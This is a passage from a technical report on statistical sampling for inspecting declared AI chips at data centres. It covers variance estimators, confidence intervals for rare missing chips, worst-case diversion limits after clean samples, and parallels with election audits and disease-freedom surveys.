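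The standard variance formulas then fail in opposite directions. Any two sites in the sample have a joint selection probability above the product of their separate ones, so the Sen-Yates-Grundy site term can only be zero or negative. With the example country's findings, it would be −5.6 million for the medium sites. *A Conditional Empirical Likelihood Based Method for Model Parameter Estimation* (2019) also reports negative estimates in its simulations of systematic sampling. According to Aronow and Samii's *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, the Horvitz-Thompson version is too high on average for counts like these, which are never negative. If every medium site were missing exactly 25 chips, and inspectors counted them all at each site they visited, every systematic sample would give the correct total of 1,000. The true variance would be zero, but the Horvitz-Thompson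 estimate of it would be 800,000.

Inspectors can avoid joint probabilities of zero by putting the list in random order before taking every fifth site, but they then lose the even spread. They also need to visit at least two sites in any class where they don't visit every site, because with only one small site in the sample, for example, every pair of small sites would have a joint probability of zero.

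Some designs avoid neighboring sites without being strictly systematic, and their joint probabilities are too complicated to calculate. Inspectors can estimate them by running the selection program many thousands of times and counting how often each pair is selected. Greene and Dasgupta (2026), in *Variance Estimation Under Local Pivotal Methods*, found that variance estimates based on such counts can be too high. Where a test showed no clear dependence between two units, they replaced the count-based joint probability with the product of the units' separate probabilities. This worked well when the quantity of interest closely followed the characteristics used to spread the sample, but less well when it didn't, and smuggling probably doesn't follow them closely.

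### Hájek's approximation and the site-only shortcut

Hájek found in 1964 that inspectors can often do without joint probabilities. His approximation replaces the site term with

the sum of (1 − πᵢ) × (t̂ᵢ ÷ πᵢ − R)² over the visited sites,

where R is the average of the weighted site estimates, with each site counted in proportion to 1 − πᵢ. It suits "high entropy" designs, which Brewer and Donadio (2003), in *The High Entropy Variance of the Horvitz-Thompson Estimator*, describe as those that leave no detectable pattern or ordering in the sample. Simple random sampling is one, and systematic selection from a meaningfully ordered list is the main exception.

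The version that Brewer and Donadio attribute to Hájek also multiplies the sum by n ÷ (n − 1), where n is the number of sites visited. Chauvet and Vallée leave this factor out because it hardly matters in a large sample. With only two small sites visited, though, the factor is 2. The approximation for the small class is 245,000 with the factor, the same as before, and half that without it. Leaving it out would lower the national standard error from about 1,080 to 970.

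Brewer and Donadio tested several such approximations on nine populations of 10 to 20 units, such as farms and cities, with samples of two. Hájek's version was off by at most about 6% on average, and their own preferred version by about 2%. The errors tended to be larger in populations with outliers, which is a concern here because a site with many missing chips would be an outlier.

An even simpler shortcut is to use the site term alone. This works because the site term already includes much of the error from choosing chips, as the table of variances showed. Chauvet and Vallée prove that the shortcut approaches the true variance as the sample grows if the part it leaves out, the sum of V over all sites, becomes negligible compared with the rest. That happens when inspectors visit only a small share of the sites. In their simulations, with 2,000 sites of about 40 units each, the shortcut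 was at most 7% too low, even when the sample included a tenth of the sites.

In the example country, the shortcut gives a standard error of about 1,020, which is close to the correct value. But it gives zero for the large sites, where all the variance comes from the chip term. *Coupling Methods for Multistage Sampling* (Chauvet, 2015) discusses another shortcut, which treats the sites as if the computer had drawn them with replacement. This removes the factor 1 − a/A and tends to give a variance that is too high. Here the standard error would be about 1,225. This second shortcut is the better choice for inspectors who want a quick figure and would rather overstate their uncertainty.

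Chauvet and Vallée's proofs also cover the full variance estimators, but only in the limit as the number of visited sites grows. They require that inspectors leave a fair share of sites unvisited, that sites are of comparable size, and that the average value per unit is not close to zero. The example country's medium class meets the first two conditions reasonably well but not the third, because only about 0.2% of chips are missing. Inspectors visit every large site, which breaks the first condition, and only two small sites, which is far too few for a large-sample result to apply. Even with well-behaved data, variance estimates in the simulations were typically off by about a third with 20 sites and a tenth with 200. Checking 10 units per site instead of 5 made little difference.

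Chauvet, Bouriaud and Duong (2026), in *Inference for two-stage sampling in spatial surveys*, extend the theory to surveys of continuous land, such as forest inventories, and to ratios of two totals. Inspectors would need a ratio to estimate, say, the share of missing chips that are a newer model, but the new proofs do not cover lists of separate items like chips. The simulations are more directly useful. Hájek's approximation without the correction factor was about 10% too low for totals with ten sites per class, and about 5% too low with 20. Leaving out n ÷ (n − 1) would produce almost exactly these errors, so inspectors with small classes should include it. For ratios, the approximation was 14% to 16% too low with ten sites per class.

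### When every checked chip is present

All of these formulas break down when inspectors find no discrepancies. Every site's estimated number and fraction of missing chips are then zero, so the estimated variation is zero both between and within sites. The estimate is 0 missing chips with a standard error of 0, as if inspectors had counted all one million chips.

The variance estimator is still unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true variance over all possible draws, but the standard error calculated from any single draw can be far from the true one. If 2,000 chips are missing from one medium site, the true standard error is 4,030. Inspectors calculate a standard error of zero in the 80% of draws that leave the site out, and about 9,000 in the other 20%.

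The same thing can happen in just one class. If the three chips at the small site had been present, the national estimate would have been 1,500, and the standard error would have fallen from about 1,080 to 960. The estimate would have seemed more precise, even though inspectors would still have visited only two of the hundred small sites.

Financial auditors have the same problem, because most of the records they check contain no errors. National Academies Press' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes one approach, which is to estimate the total correct value of all the accounts from the sampled ones and compare it with the recorded total. The standard deviation is then above zero even if the sample contains no errors. But Kenneth Stringer, who worked on sampling methods for an accounting firm, objected in 1963 that different error-free samples would give different estimates,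 although an auditor should draw the same conclusion from all of them. The method also wouldn't help in the example country, because all sites in a class have the same number of chips. After a clean sample, counting the chips that are present would still give an estimate of zero missing, with a standard error of zero. To set a limit in that case, inspectors have to calculate how likely they would have been to miss a diversion of a given size.

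## Approximate confidence intervals when few missing chips are found

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a rule that should capture the true total in 95% of possible draws. The rule's coverage is the share of draws in which it actually does. The textbook rule, the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the example country, the estimate is 2,000 missing chips and the standard error is about 1,080, so the interval runs from about −110 to 4,110.

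The lower end can't be right, since the inspectors already know of 12 missing chips. They could cut the interval off at 12, but the upper end would still be too low more often than it should be.

### Why the textbook interval fails

The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which is symmetric. Estimates of missing chips are lopsided, because they can't go below zero but one site with many missing chips can push them very high. Skewness measures this asymmetry. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard error, and it is zero for a normal distribution. Kott (2020), in *Better Coverage Intervals for Estimators from a Complex Sample Survey*, cites a rule of thumb that Wald intervals need a skewness below about 0.2. If 2,000 chips were missing evenly across the example country, the skewness would already be about 0.29. It would be about 1.6 if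 they were all missing from one medium site, and 4.8 if two small sites were empty.

The part of the standard error due to the choice of sites is also estimated from only eight medium sites and two small ones. A common remedy is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error. Ten sites in two classes give 10 − 2 = 8 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.31. The interval then runs from about −480 to 4,480. Its upper end is more cautious, but its lower end is even further below zero, which is impossible for a count of missing chips.

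Finally, the standard error rises and falls with the estimate, so an estimate that happens to be too low comes with a narrow interval. If the computer had picked a medium site with nothing missing instead of the one where inspectors found six missing chips, the estimate would have been 1,000, the standard error about 570 and the upper end of the interval about 2,120. If it had picked the site with six missing chips and a second one just as bad, the estimate would have been 3,000 and the upper end about 5,600.

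Kott, Andersson and Nerman (2001), in *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data*, simulated 50,000 samples of 100 units with very unequal weights, where 5% of the population had the trait of interest. The 95% Wald interval contained the true share in only 75.6% of samples. The whole interval was below the true share in 24.2% of samples and above it in 0.1%. An interval that is too low would lead inspectors to report too few missing chips.

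### Design effect and effective sample size

Most alternatives to the Wald interval adjust methods for independent draws to account for clustering. The adjustment uses the design effect, the variance of the estimate divided by the variance it would have if inspectors drew the same number of chips directly from the national list. A direct draw of 6,000 chips with 0.2% missing would give a variance of about 333,000. The two-stage sample's estimated variance is 1,160,000, so the design effect is about 3.5.

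The effective sample size is the actual sample size divided by the design effect. Here it is about 1,720, which means that the 6,000 checks are about as informative as 1,720 independent ones. At a rate of 0.2%, that corresponds to 3.4 missing chips rather than 12. (The formulas below accept fractions.)

A design effect of 3.5 doesn't require chips at the same site to be very alike. If inspectors check m chips at each site and ρ is the correlation between two chips at the same site, the design effect is roughly

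1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With m = 300, a correlation of only 0.008 is enough to give 3.5.

The effective sample size also depends on what inspectors are estimating. In an example from *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. In the example country, suppose as before that five of the 12 missing chips are newer models, three from the large site and two from the medium one. The design effect for newer chips alone is then about 1.3 and the effective sample size about 4,600, mainly because more of the estimate comes from a site that inspectors were certain to visit.

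The drop from 12 missing chips to 3.4 matters because the Wald interval gets worse as the count shrinks, even when draws are independent. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) reports simulations of events with a one-in-a-million chance. When the number of trials was large enough to expect ten events, the 95% Wald interval had a coverage of about 93%. With five expected events, this fell to 87%, while two of the alternatives described below, the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, covered 96% and 98%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in samples of fewer than 50, where Wald coverage was often below 90% for proportions near 1. (The arithmetic is the same for proportions near 0.)

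### The Korn-Graubard interval

The Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, avoids the normal distribution altogether. Suppose inspectors draw n chips independently and find x missing. The 95% upper limit is the missing share P at which they would have had only a 5% chance of finding x or fewer:

the sum of C(n, t) × Pᵗ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵗ over t = 0, 1, …, x = 0.05,

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t chips from n. For 12 missing out of 6,000, P is about 0.32%, or 3,240 chips nationwide. With independent draws, a limit computed this way is at least as high as the true share in at least 95% of samples, whatever that share is.

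Chips from the same site are not independent draws. The Korn-Graubard interval, introduced in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (1998), accounts for this by replacing n with the effective sample size and x with the effective sample size times the estimated share missing. Since x is no longer a whole number, inspectors use an equivalent form of the equation, in which P is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. With n = 1,720 and x = 3.44, the upper limit is about 4,900 missing chips. The two-sided 95% interval runs from about 480 to 5,470, so it no longer includes impossible values.

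*Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) describes a further correction for the small number of sites. It shrinks the effective sample size by the squared ratio of two t-distribution multipliers, one based on the number of units and the other on the number of sampled clusters minus the number of classes. Twenty sites in three classes give 17 degrees of freedom and an upper limit of about 5,100. But this includes the ten large sites, which provide no information about how much unvisited sites might differ. Excluding them leaves 8 degrees of freedom, as before, and raises the limit to about 5,400.

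In Graubard and Korn's simulations, their interval had better coverage than the normal-based one and two other alternatives. Gray, Haslett and Kuzmicich write in *Confidence Intervals for Proportions Estimated from Complex Sample Designs* that those simulations imitated US household surveys, which select a few large clusters and a fairly large number of units from each. The example country's design is similar. Gray and colleagues wanted to use the method for a New Zealand gambling survey that interviewed one person per household, with some weights 40 times as large as others. They didn't trust the earlier simulations for such a different design, so they checked the method by resampling their own data. Inspectors with an unusual design would be wise to run a similar check.

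### Wilson, Jeffreys and Kott-Liu limits

The Wilson interval keeps the normal distribution but changes the standard error. The Wald interval calculates the standard error once, from the estimated share. Wilson's method recalculates it for every possible true share P, and keeps those values of P that satisfy

(p̂ − P)² ≤ z² × P(1 − P) ÷ n,

where p̂ is the estimated share and z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval or 1.645 for a one-sided limit. A low estimate therefore no longer produces an unduly small standard error. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* extends the method to clustered samples by replacing n with the effective sample size. The upper limit for the example country is then about 4,720.

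The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a beta prior for the missing share, with both parameters equal to ½, and updates it with the sample. The upper limit is the 95th percentile of the resulting beta distribution, which has parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½. With the effective numbers, this limit is about 4,450 chips.

Kott and Liu's method corrects for skewness directly. Let v be the estimated variance of the estimate, and let b be its estimated third central moment (the average cubed deviation from the mean) divided by v. The upper limit is

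T̂ + δ + √(z²v + δ²), where δ = b × (1/6 + z²/3).

If b is zero, this is the one-sided Wald limit. If high estimates are further from the mean than low ones, b is positive and the limit is higher.

Kott points out that inspectors can't estimate the third moment unless they visit at least three sites in every class, and the example country's inspectors visit only two small sites. Kott offers a simpler formula for b that ignores clustering. It gives a limit of about 3,960, which is probably far too low because clustering is the main source of skewness here. Kott and colleagues suggest pooling all the classes for a related calculation. Doing that here gives a skewness of about 0.79 and a limit of about 4,890, but Kott warns that pooling can bias the skewness in either direction.

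| Method | 95% upper limit on missing chips |
|---|---|
| Wald | 3,770 |
| Kott-Liu, ignoring clustering | 3,960 |
| Jeffreys | 4,450 |
| Wilson | 4,720 |
| Korn-Graubard | 4,860 |
| Kott-Liu, classes pooled | 4,890 |
| Korn-Graubard, 17 degrees of freedom | 5,100 |
| Korn-Graubard, 8 degrees of freedom | 5,420 |

All eight limits come from the same 12 missing chips and the same estimated variance. A government that wanted to report a low number could look at the results and then pick the method that gives the lowest one, so inspectors should choose the method in advance. They should also check their software's settings, because SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* lists Wald limits as the default.

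### How well the intervals perform in simulations

Franco and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They simulated populations of 10,000 units in four classes, with clusters of one, three, five or seven units. The share with the trait was 5%, 10% or 30%, and samples ranged from 30 to 280 units. For each of 648 combinations of settings, they drew 10,000 samples and calculated eight types of interval.

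Franco and colleagues found that the Wald interval did poorly even with the true design effect, and they conclude that it "should not be used". The other intervals rarely fell far short of 95% coverage with the true design effect. But inspectors must estimate the design effect from their sample. When Franco and colleagues did this, all the intervals could fall short of 95% coverage under clustering, especially when the effective number of units with the trait was small.

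This suggests the main weakness is the estimated design effect, and the earlier simulation by Kott and colleagues supports that. In the setting where the Wald interval covered 75.6%, a Wilson interval with an estimated effective sample size covered only 81.6%. A version that calculated the effective sample size from the weights alone covered 94.6%. That version assumes the trait is unrelated to the weights, which was true in the simulation but might not be true of smuggling.

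Franco and colleagues got better coverage by estimating the design effect with a simple model, which assumes that the correlation between two units in the same cluster is the same throughout the population. This made intervals about 7% wider on average. Coverage was still worst with clusters of seven and a correlation of 0.25, where even the Clopper-Pearson interval fell below the nominal level, though by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

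They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, rate the Jeffreys interval nearly as highly, and would use Clopper-Pearson only if avoiding undercoverage is the top priority. It arguably is for an upper limit on missing chips, because a limit that is too low could hide a diversion, while one that is too high mostly leads to more inspections. That favors the Korn-Graubard interval with the correction for few sites.

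The conditions in these simulations are also much easier than those in a chip inspection. The example country's sites have 1,000 to 50,000 chips rather than seven, and only about 0.2% of its chips appear to be missing. Franco and colleagues also excluded every sample with an estimated variance of zero, including every sample in which no unit had the trait. Their coverage figures therefore omit cases in which inspectors would find no missing chips.

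### Diversions at sites that nobody visits

Coverage can fall well below 95% when the trait is concentrated in a thinly sampled part of the population. In *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, Liu and Kott simulated samples of 50 units from three equally large classes, with no clustering, taking 30 units from one class and 10 from each of the others. When a rare trait was concentrated in one of the thinly sampled classes, coverage fell as low as 87.8% for the 95% Clopper-Pearson limit and 74.1% for another method. Coverage was generally better when they sampled every class at the same rate, as the example country's inspectors do.

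Equal rates don't solve the problem of unvisited sites. Suppose that ordinary failures account for 2,000 missing chips, spread evenly over the country, and that a smuggler has taken another 5,000 from one medium site. In the 80% of draws that leave out that site, inspectors typically find about 12 missing chips scattered over the 20 sites they visit, so the estimated design effect is close to 1 and the Korn-Graubard limit is around 3,240. With a design effect of 1, the limit would reach the true total of 7,000 only if inspectors found about 32 missing chips, which would almost never happen unless they visited the smuggler's site. The nominal 95% limit would therefore reach the true total in only about 20% of draws.

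The other methods fail in the same way, because they all estimate how much sites differ by comparing the ones inspectors visited. If those sites look alike, the estimated variance, design effect and skewness are all small, even if an unvisited site has lost half its chips. The correction for degrees of freedom helps only a little. With 8 degrees of freedom, it would raise the limit in this example to about 3,400.

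If inspectors find nothing missing, the estimated variance is zero, and the formula for the effective sample size becomes zero divided by zero. Liu and Kott follow Korn and Graubard in using the actual sample size in such cases, which treats the 6,000 checks as independent. The upper limit is then about 500 chips, even if a smuggler has taken 2,000 from a medium site that nobody visited. A safe limit has to allow for chips missing from the 130 unvisited sites, however similar the 20 visited sites look to one another.

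## The largest diversion a clean sample leaves possible

Suppose the inspectors in the example country find all 6,000 chips they check. The standard error is then zero, so they can't use it to estimate how much they might have missed. They can instead calculate the largest number of chips that could be missing while still leaving at least a 5% chance of a clean sample, one in which every checked chip is present and correctly identified. That number is 120,000 for the two-stage sample, compared with about 500 if they had drawn the 6,000 chips one at a time from the national list.

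### Chips drawn one at a time

Suppose inspectors draw n chips at random from a list of N, and D of the N are missing. There are C(N, n) possible samples, and C(N − D, n) of them contain no missing chip, so

chance of a clean sample = C(N − D, n) ÷ C(N, n).

The hypergeometric formula gives the chance that a sample includes none of the missing chips. With a million chips and 6,000 checks, each missing chip has a 0.994 chance of being left out of the sample, and the chance that all D missing chips are left out is about 0.994 to the power D. This comes to 5.02% for 497 missing chips and 4.99% for 498, so the 95% upper limit is 497. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009), an industrial standard for samples without defects, uses the same formula but reports the first number for which the chance is below 5%, here 498.

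A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. On a very long list, each check has the same chance p of finding a missing chip, where p is the missing share, so the chance that all n checks are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 2.996 ÷ n, or roughly 3 ÷ n. For 6,000 checks, the limit is 3 ÷ 6,000 = 0.05% of the list, or 500 chips. The rule is very accurate for large samples and poor for tiny ones. In ASTM's table, the limit after 1,000 clean checks is 0.2991%, close to the rule's 0.3%, but the limit after five clean checks is 45%, well below the rule's 60%.

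*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) retells a medical example that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. A standard imaging contrast agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients, none of whom had the reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 3 ÷ 167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the standard agent's risk. Even if the two agents were equally risky, a group of 167 patients would have no reactions about 78% of the time.

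Wright (1990), in *When Zero Defectives Appear in a Sample*, shows that after a clean sample, confidence that nothing is missing can't exceed the sampling fraction, the share of the list that inspectors checked. If exactly one chip is missing, a sample of 6,000 out of a million has a 0.6% chance of including it. Inspectors who declared that nothing was missing after every clean sample would then be wrong in 99.4% of draws, so their confidence is 0.6%. To reach 95%, they would have to check 950,000 chips. The two-stage sample does no better, because it also gives every chip a 0.6% chance of being checked.

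### The worst way to spread the missing chips

For a two-stage sample, the rule of three gives an interval that is far too narrow, because it doesn't account for the sites that nobody visits.

Inspectors don't know how the missing chips are spread, so a safe limit has to allow for every possibility. For each national total, they look for the arrangement of missing chips that is most likely to produce a clean sample. If that arrangement has at least a 5% chance of doing so, the total remains possible. The upper limit is the largest total that passes this test. If the true total is higher than that, every arrangement has less than a 5% chance of a clean sample, so inspectors will wrongly report this limit in less than 5% of draws. (The next section covers limits for samples in which some chips are missing.)

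There are usually too many arrangements to try them all. *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples*, a chapter on limits of this kind, calculates that 300 items can be spread over ten groups of 400 in about 6.3 × 10¹⁶ ways. Most arrangements can be skipped, because they are clearly worse for the smuggler than a few simple ones.

Inspectors visit all ten large sites, so a chip missing from one of them goes unnoticed only if they don't happen to check it. Each such chip has a 0.6% chance of being checked, so only about 500 could stay hidden. Inspectors may not visit a given medium or small site, but if they do, they will almost certainly notice a large loss. For example, if 300 of a medium site's 10,000 chips are missing, the chance that 300 checks miss all of them is about one in 10,000. Taking the other 9,700 chips therefore adds practically no risk for the smuggler, so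 the worst case is that the smuggler empties some of these sites completely and leaves the rest alone.

Higgins, Rivest and Stark prove a similar result in *Sharper p-Values For Stratified Election Audits* for audits in which officials recount all the ballots in a random sample of batches from each county. Concentrating errors in the batches that can hold the most does at least as much damage to the election result as placing them in other batches, and is at least as hard to detect.

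If a smuggler empties b medium sites and c small ones, the sample is clean only if inspectors visit none of them:

chance of a clean sample = [C(40 − b, 8) ÷ C(40, 8)] × [C(100 − c, 2) ÷ C(100, 2)].

The two fractions multiply because the computer draws each size class separately. Higgins and colleagues multiply the same kind of fraction across counties. For each number of medium sites, the table shows the largest number of small sites that keeps the chance at 5% or more:

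| Medium sites emptied | Small sites emptied | Chips missing | Chance of a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 77,000 | 0.0511 |
| 7 | 47 | 117,000 | 0.0503 |
| 8 | 39 | 119,000 | 0.0506 |
| 9 | 30 | 120,000 | 0.0500 |
| 10 | 18 | 118,000 | 0.0511 |
| 11 | 5 | 115,000 | 0.0503 |

The largest total is 120,000 missing chips, from nine medium sites and 30 small ones. The chance that inspectors miss all nine medium sites is 0.1026, and the chance that they miss all 30 small ones is 0.4879, so the chance that they miss all 39 is just over 0.05. After a clean sample, 12% of the country's declared chips could therefore still be missing, which is twelve times the diversion that CNAS wants inspectors to be able to catch.

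Higgins and colleagues compare this kind of problem to a shoplifter's choice of items, each with its own value and risk, to reach a certain total value at the lowest risk. Here, emptying a ninth medium site yields 10,000 chips and lowers the chance of escape by 25%. Alternatively, emptying 40 small sites rather than 30 would yield another 10,000 chips and lower the chance of escape by 27%. The smuggler does best when these two added risks are about equal.

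Smaller diversions are much more likely to go undetected. If a smuggler took 31,000 chips by emptying two medium sites and 11 small ones, there would be about an even chance of a clean sample.

A simpler method also gives a valid limit, but a much higher one. *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples* describes a method that Wright proposed in 1991, in which inspectors set a separate limit for each class and add them up. For the total to have 95% confidence, each of the three limits needs about 98.3% confidence. The limits are then 14 empty medium sites, 86 empty small sites and about 700 chips missing from large sites, or roughly 227,000 missing chips in all. The total is so high because it combines the worst cases for all three classes, and inspectors would almost never get a clean sample if all three were true at once.

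### More visits, not more checks

Counting all 582,000 chips at the 20 visited sites wouldn't lower the limit of 120,000 missing chips. In the worst case, every chip at those sites is present, and the missing chips were all taken from 39 of the 130 sites that nobody entered.

Only more visits can lower the limit. Doubling them, from eight medium sites and two small ones to 16 and four, would lower it to about 59,000. Making all ten extra visits to medium sites would lower it only to 79,000, because the smuggler could switch to emptying 69 small sites and one medium site.

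Election auditors can also use a much smaller sample if they divide it well among counties. In Minnesota's 2006 Senate race, officials audited 202 precincts across 87 counties. Higgins and colleagues calculate that 109 precincts would have given equally strong evidence if the largest error found had been the same. That sample would have included 11 precincts from the largest county instead of eight, and one from each of the smallest counties instead of two.

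### Assuming that no site has lost most of its chips

The limit of 120,000 assumes that sites can be completely empty, which may seem unlikely. If inspectors could be sure that no site had lost more than 10% of its chips, a medium site could be missing at most 1,000 and a small site at most 100. Inspectors visiting a site would still detect a loss of that size almost every time, so the worst case still involves nine medium sites and 30 small ones, but the total falls to 9,000 + 3,000 = 12,000 missing chips.

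Other caps change the limit roughly in proportion:

| Largest share any site can have lost | Upper limit after the same clean sample |
|---|---|
| 100% | 120,000 |
| 50% | 60,000 |
| 20% | 24,000 |
| 10% | 12,000 |
| 1% | about 1,250 |
| The same share at every site | about 500 |

If at most 1% of a site's chips can be missing, the limit is slightly above 1,200 because a visit no longer always reveals the loss. For example, if 100 of a medium site's 10,000 chips are missing, inspectors who check 300 chips will find no loss about 5% of the time.

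The inspectors' findings are the same in every row, so the difference between 500 and 120,000 comes from the assumption. A government that reports 500 is assuming that chips disappear at the same rate everywhere.

A cap also has to hold at every site. If one medium site could have lost all its chips while all others stayed within the 10% cap, the limit would rise from 12,000 to 21,000 chips.

Inspectors could instead assume a limit on the number of dishonest sites. If no more than three sites could have lost any chips, the worst case would be three empty medium sites, or 30,000 chips. That assumption might be reasonable if the sites belong to many rival companies that are unlikely to conspire. It would be much harder to defend if the government runs the sites or wants to hide chips from a treaty's inspectors.

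### Sites drawn in proportion to their size

Another common design has a single formula for the worst-case limit. The computer draws sites m times with replacement, each with probability proportional to its declared chip count, as for the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator. For each draw, inspectors visit the site and check a fresh random batch of chips.

Consider only the first chip they check on each draw. The chance of drawing site i is Nᵢ ÷ N, where N is now the national total of declared chips, and the chance that the first chip is missing is then pᵢ, the site's shortfall fraction. Adding up over all the sites gives

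(N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + …) ÷ N = T ÷ N.

So the first chip has a chance T ÷ N of being missing, however the missing chips are spread. The chance that all m first chips are present is (1 − T/N)ᵐ, and the chance of a clean sample can't be higher than that. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the limit

T = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/m)),

which is about 3N ÷ m when m is large. This is the rule of three again, but with site draws in place of chips. The other 299 chips in each batch don't lower the limit. They help if losses are thinly spread, but at an empty site the first chip already reveals the problem.

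For 20 draws, the formula gives about 139,000 missing chips (the 3N ÷ m shortcut gives 150,000). The example country's design has a slightly lower limit, 120,000, because its 20 visits always go to 20 different sites and include all the large ones. Twenty draws with replacement would reach only about 16 different sites on average.

Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, derive the same formula for recounts and note that it holds whatever strategy the adversary follows, even if the adversary knows exactly how officials draw the precincts. They also show that favoring large precincts reduces the number of recounts needed. In their example, an Ohio congressional race has 640 precincts and an assumed winning margin of 1%, and officials want a 92% chance of catching fraud big enough to change the result. They would need to recount 193 precincts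 if all had the same chance of selection, but only about 93 if larger ones had a higher chance.

To lower the limit for missing chips to 1% of the national list, inspectors would need 299 draws. Many draws would repeat a site, so on average they would reach about 74 different sites, including nearly every large and medium site and about a quarter of the small ones. Inspectors who choose sites by size class would also have to visit 74 to bring the limit below 10,000 chips: all ten large sites, 39 of the 40 medium ones and 25 of the small ones. So if a site can lose all its chips, inspectors have to visit about half the sites in the country to rule out a 1% loss.

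Drawing chips individually would take far fewer checks. If inspectors drew 299 serial numbers from the national list and found all the chips, the limit would also be 1%, or 10,000 chips. The 229 checks that CNAS gives for a 90% chance of detection come from the same formula. Asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips would spare inspectors the travel. Avellar and Grunewald note that the US embassies or trade offices receiving the chips would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a swapped serial number or a replica. They also suggest keeping a reserve of chips to lend to owners while theirs are away.

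### What surveys for animal disease assume

Veterinary authorities face a similar problem when they want to show that a country is free of a disease. They can't test every animal, so they pick herds at random and test some animals in each. *Analysis of sampling strategies to substantiate freedom from disease in large areas*, which compares two-stage designs, points out that infected animals tend to cluster in a few herds.

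The standard method comes from two papers that Cameron and Baldock published in 1998. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, give the exact chance of detecting disease with an imperfect test in a finite population. Earlier surveys had mostly assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both. The second paper extends the method to two stages. Kopacka, in *FFD*, the guide to a software package for planning such surveys, explains how this works. The survey treats each herd as if it were one animal and the testing of that herd as an imperfect test. If d of H herds are infected, inspectors visit h herds, and S is the chance of detecting the disease in an infected herd, then

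chance of finding nothing = the sum of [C(d, y) × C(H − d, h − y) ÷ C(H, h)] × (1 − S)^y over y,

where y is the number of infected herds among those visited.

To use this formula, planners have to assume a value for d and a share of infected animals within each infected herd, which determines S. They call each assumed share a design prevalence, meaning the smallest share they would expect if the disease were present. Kopacka's example has 15,000 herds of up to 300 animals. The planners assume that at least 0.2% of herds are infected, with 20% of the animals infected in each. They use a test that detects 90% of infected animals and want a 70% chance of detecting an infected herd. Testing seven animals per herd is then enough, even in the largest herds, and they need to sample 2,036 herds for 95% confidence.

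The required sample depends heavily on these assumptions. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* assumes that 5% of herds in a zone are infected, with 30% of the animals in each infected herd carrying the virus, and calls for sampling nine animals from each of 62 herds. If 30% of herds are infected, nine herds are enough.

Even experienced planners can mistakenly treat animals sampled in groups as if each had been drawn individually. *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids*, a European plan for deer and related species, proposes sampling up to 100 areas or herds, with 30 animals from each. It applies the rule of three correctly at each stage, where 100 units can detect a prevalence of 3% among units and 30 animals can detect a prevalence of 10% within a unit. But it also states that the 3,000 animals together correspond to an overall prevalence of 0.1%, a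 figure the rule of three gives for animals drawn individually. If 1% of a large number of units were infected, with 10% of the animals infected in each of those units, the overall prevalence would also be 0.1%, yet the survey would find no infected animals about 38% of the time.

Biology can justify assuming that at least a certain share of an infected herd is infected. Kopacka explains that this share, the design prevalence, reflects how contagious the disease is. A virus that spreads easily is unlikely to infect only one cow in a herd of 300. Some thresholds are policy choices. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)* sets the national threshold at a single infected unit and allows the threshold within a unit to depend on factors such as the species, the distance to known cases and the importance of early detection. According to *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year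 compulsory intensified monitoring*, which covers a disease of sheep and goats, if the design prevalence is 10% and testing finds no cases, up to 10% of the population could still be infected.

Chip inspectors can't simply borrow these assumptions. Assuming a minimum loss per affected site would let them check fewer chips at each site, since 29 checks give a 95% chance of noticing that 10% of a site's chips are missing. But the limit would still be 120,000, because the worst case is that the affected sites are empty, and empty sites meet any minimum. To lower the limit, inspectors would need to assume a maximum loss per site, and contagion gives no reason to assume one.

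Smugglers, unlike viruses, also respond to the survey plan. If inspectors assumed that every affected site had lost at least 10% of its chips and made only 29 checks per site, a smuggler could take 1% of the chips from each site and probably escape notice at any one of them.

### What could justify a cap on losses

In their election audits, Aslam and colleagues assume that at most 20% of the votes in a precinct were changed. They follow an earlier suggestion that someone rigging an election might not dare to change more, because it would look suspicious. That is plausible when local parties and reporters can compare each precinct's result with past elections, but much less plausible for a data center, where outsiders can't see the racks. Higgins and colleagues calculate the largest possible error in each batch from the reported votes and the number of ballots, so their limit doesn't depend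 on the adversary's caution. The equivalent limit for chips is the number declared at each site, which gives 120,000 again.

A lower cap therefore needs evidence from the 130 sites that inspectors don't visit, possibly from their electricity use. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing a data center's actual power draw with the amount expected from its declared chips, to detect undeclared ones. The same comparison would probably expose a site that had lost most of its chips, unless the owner had found another use for the power, but ordinary changes in workload could easily hide a 10% loss. Power records might thus support a cap of 50%, which gives a limit of 60,000 chips, more readily than a cap of 10%.

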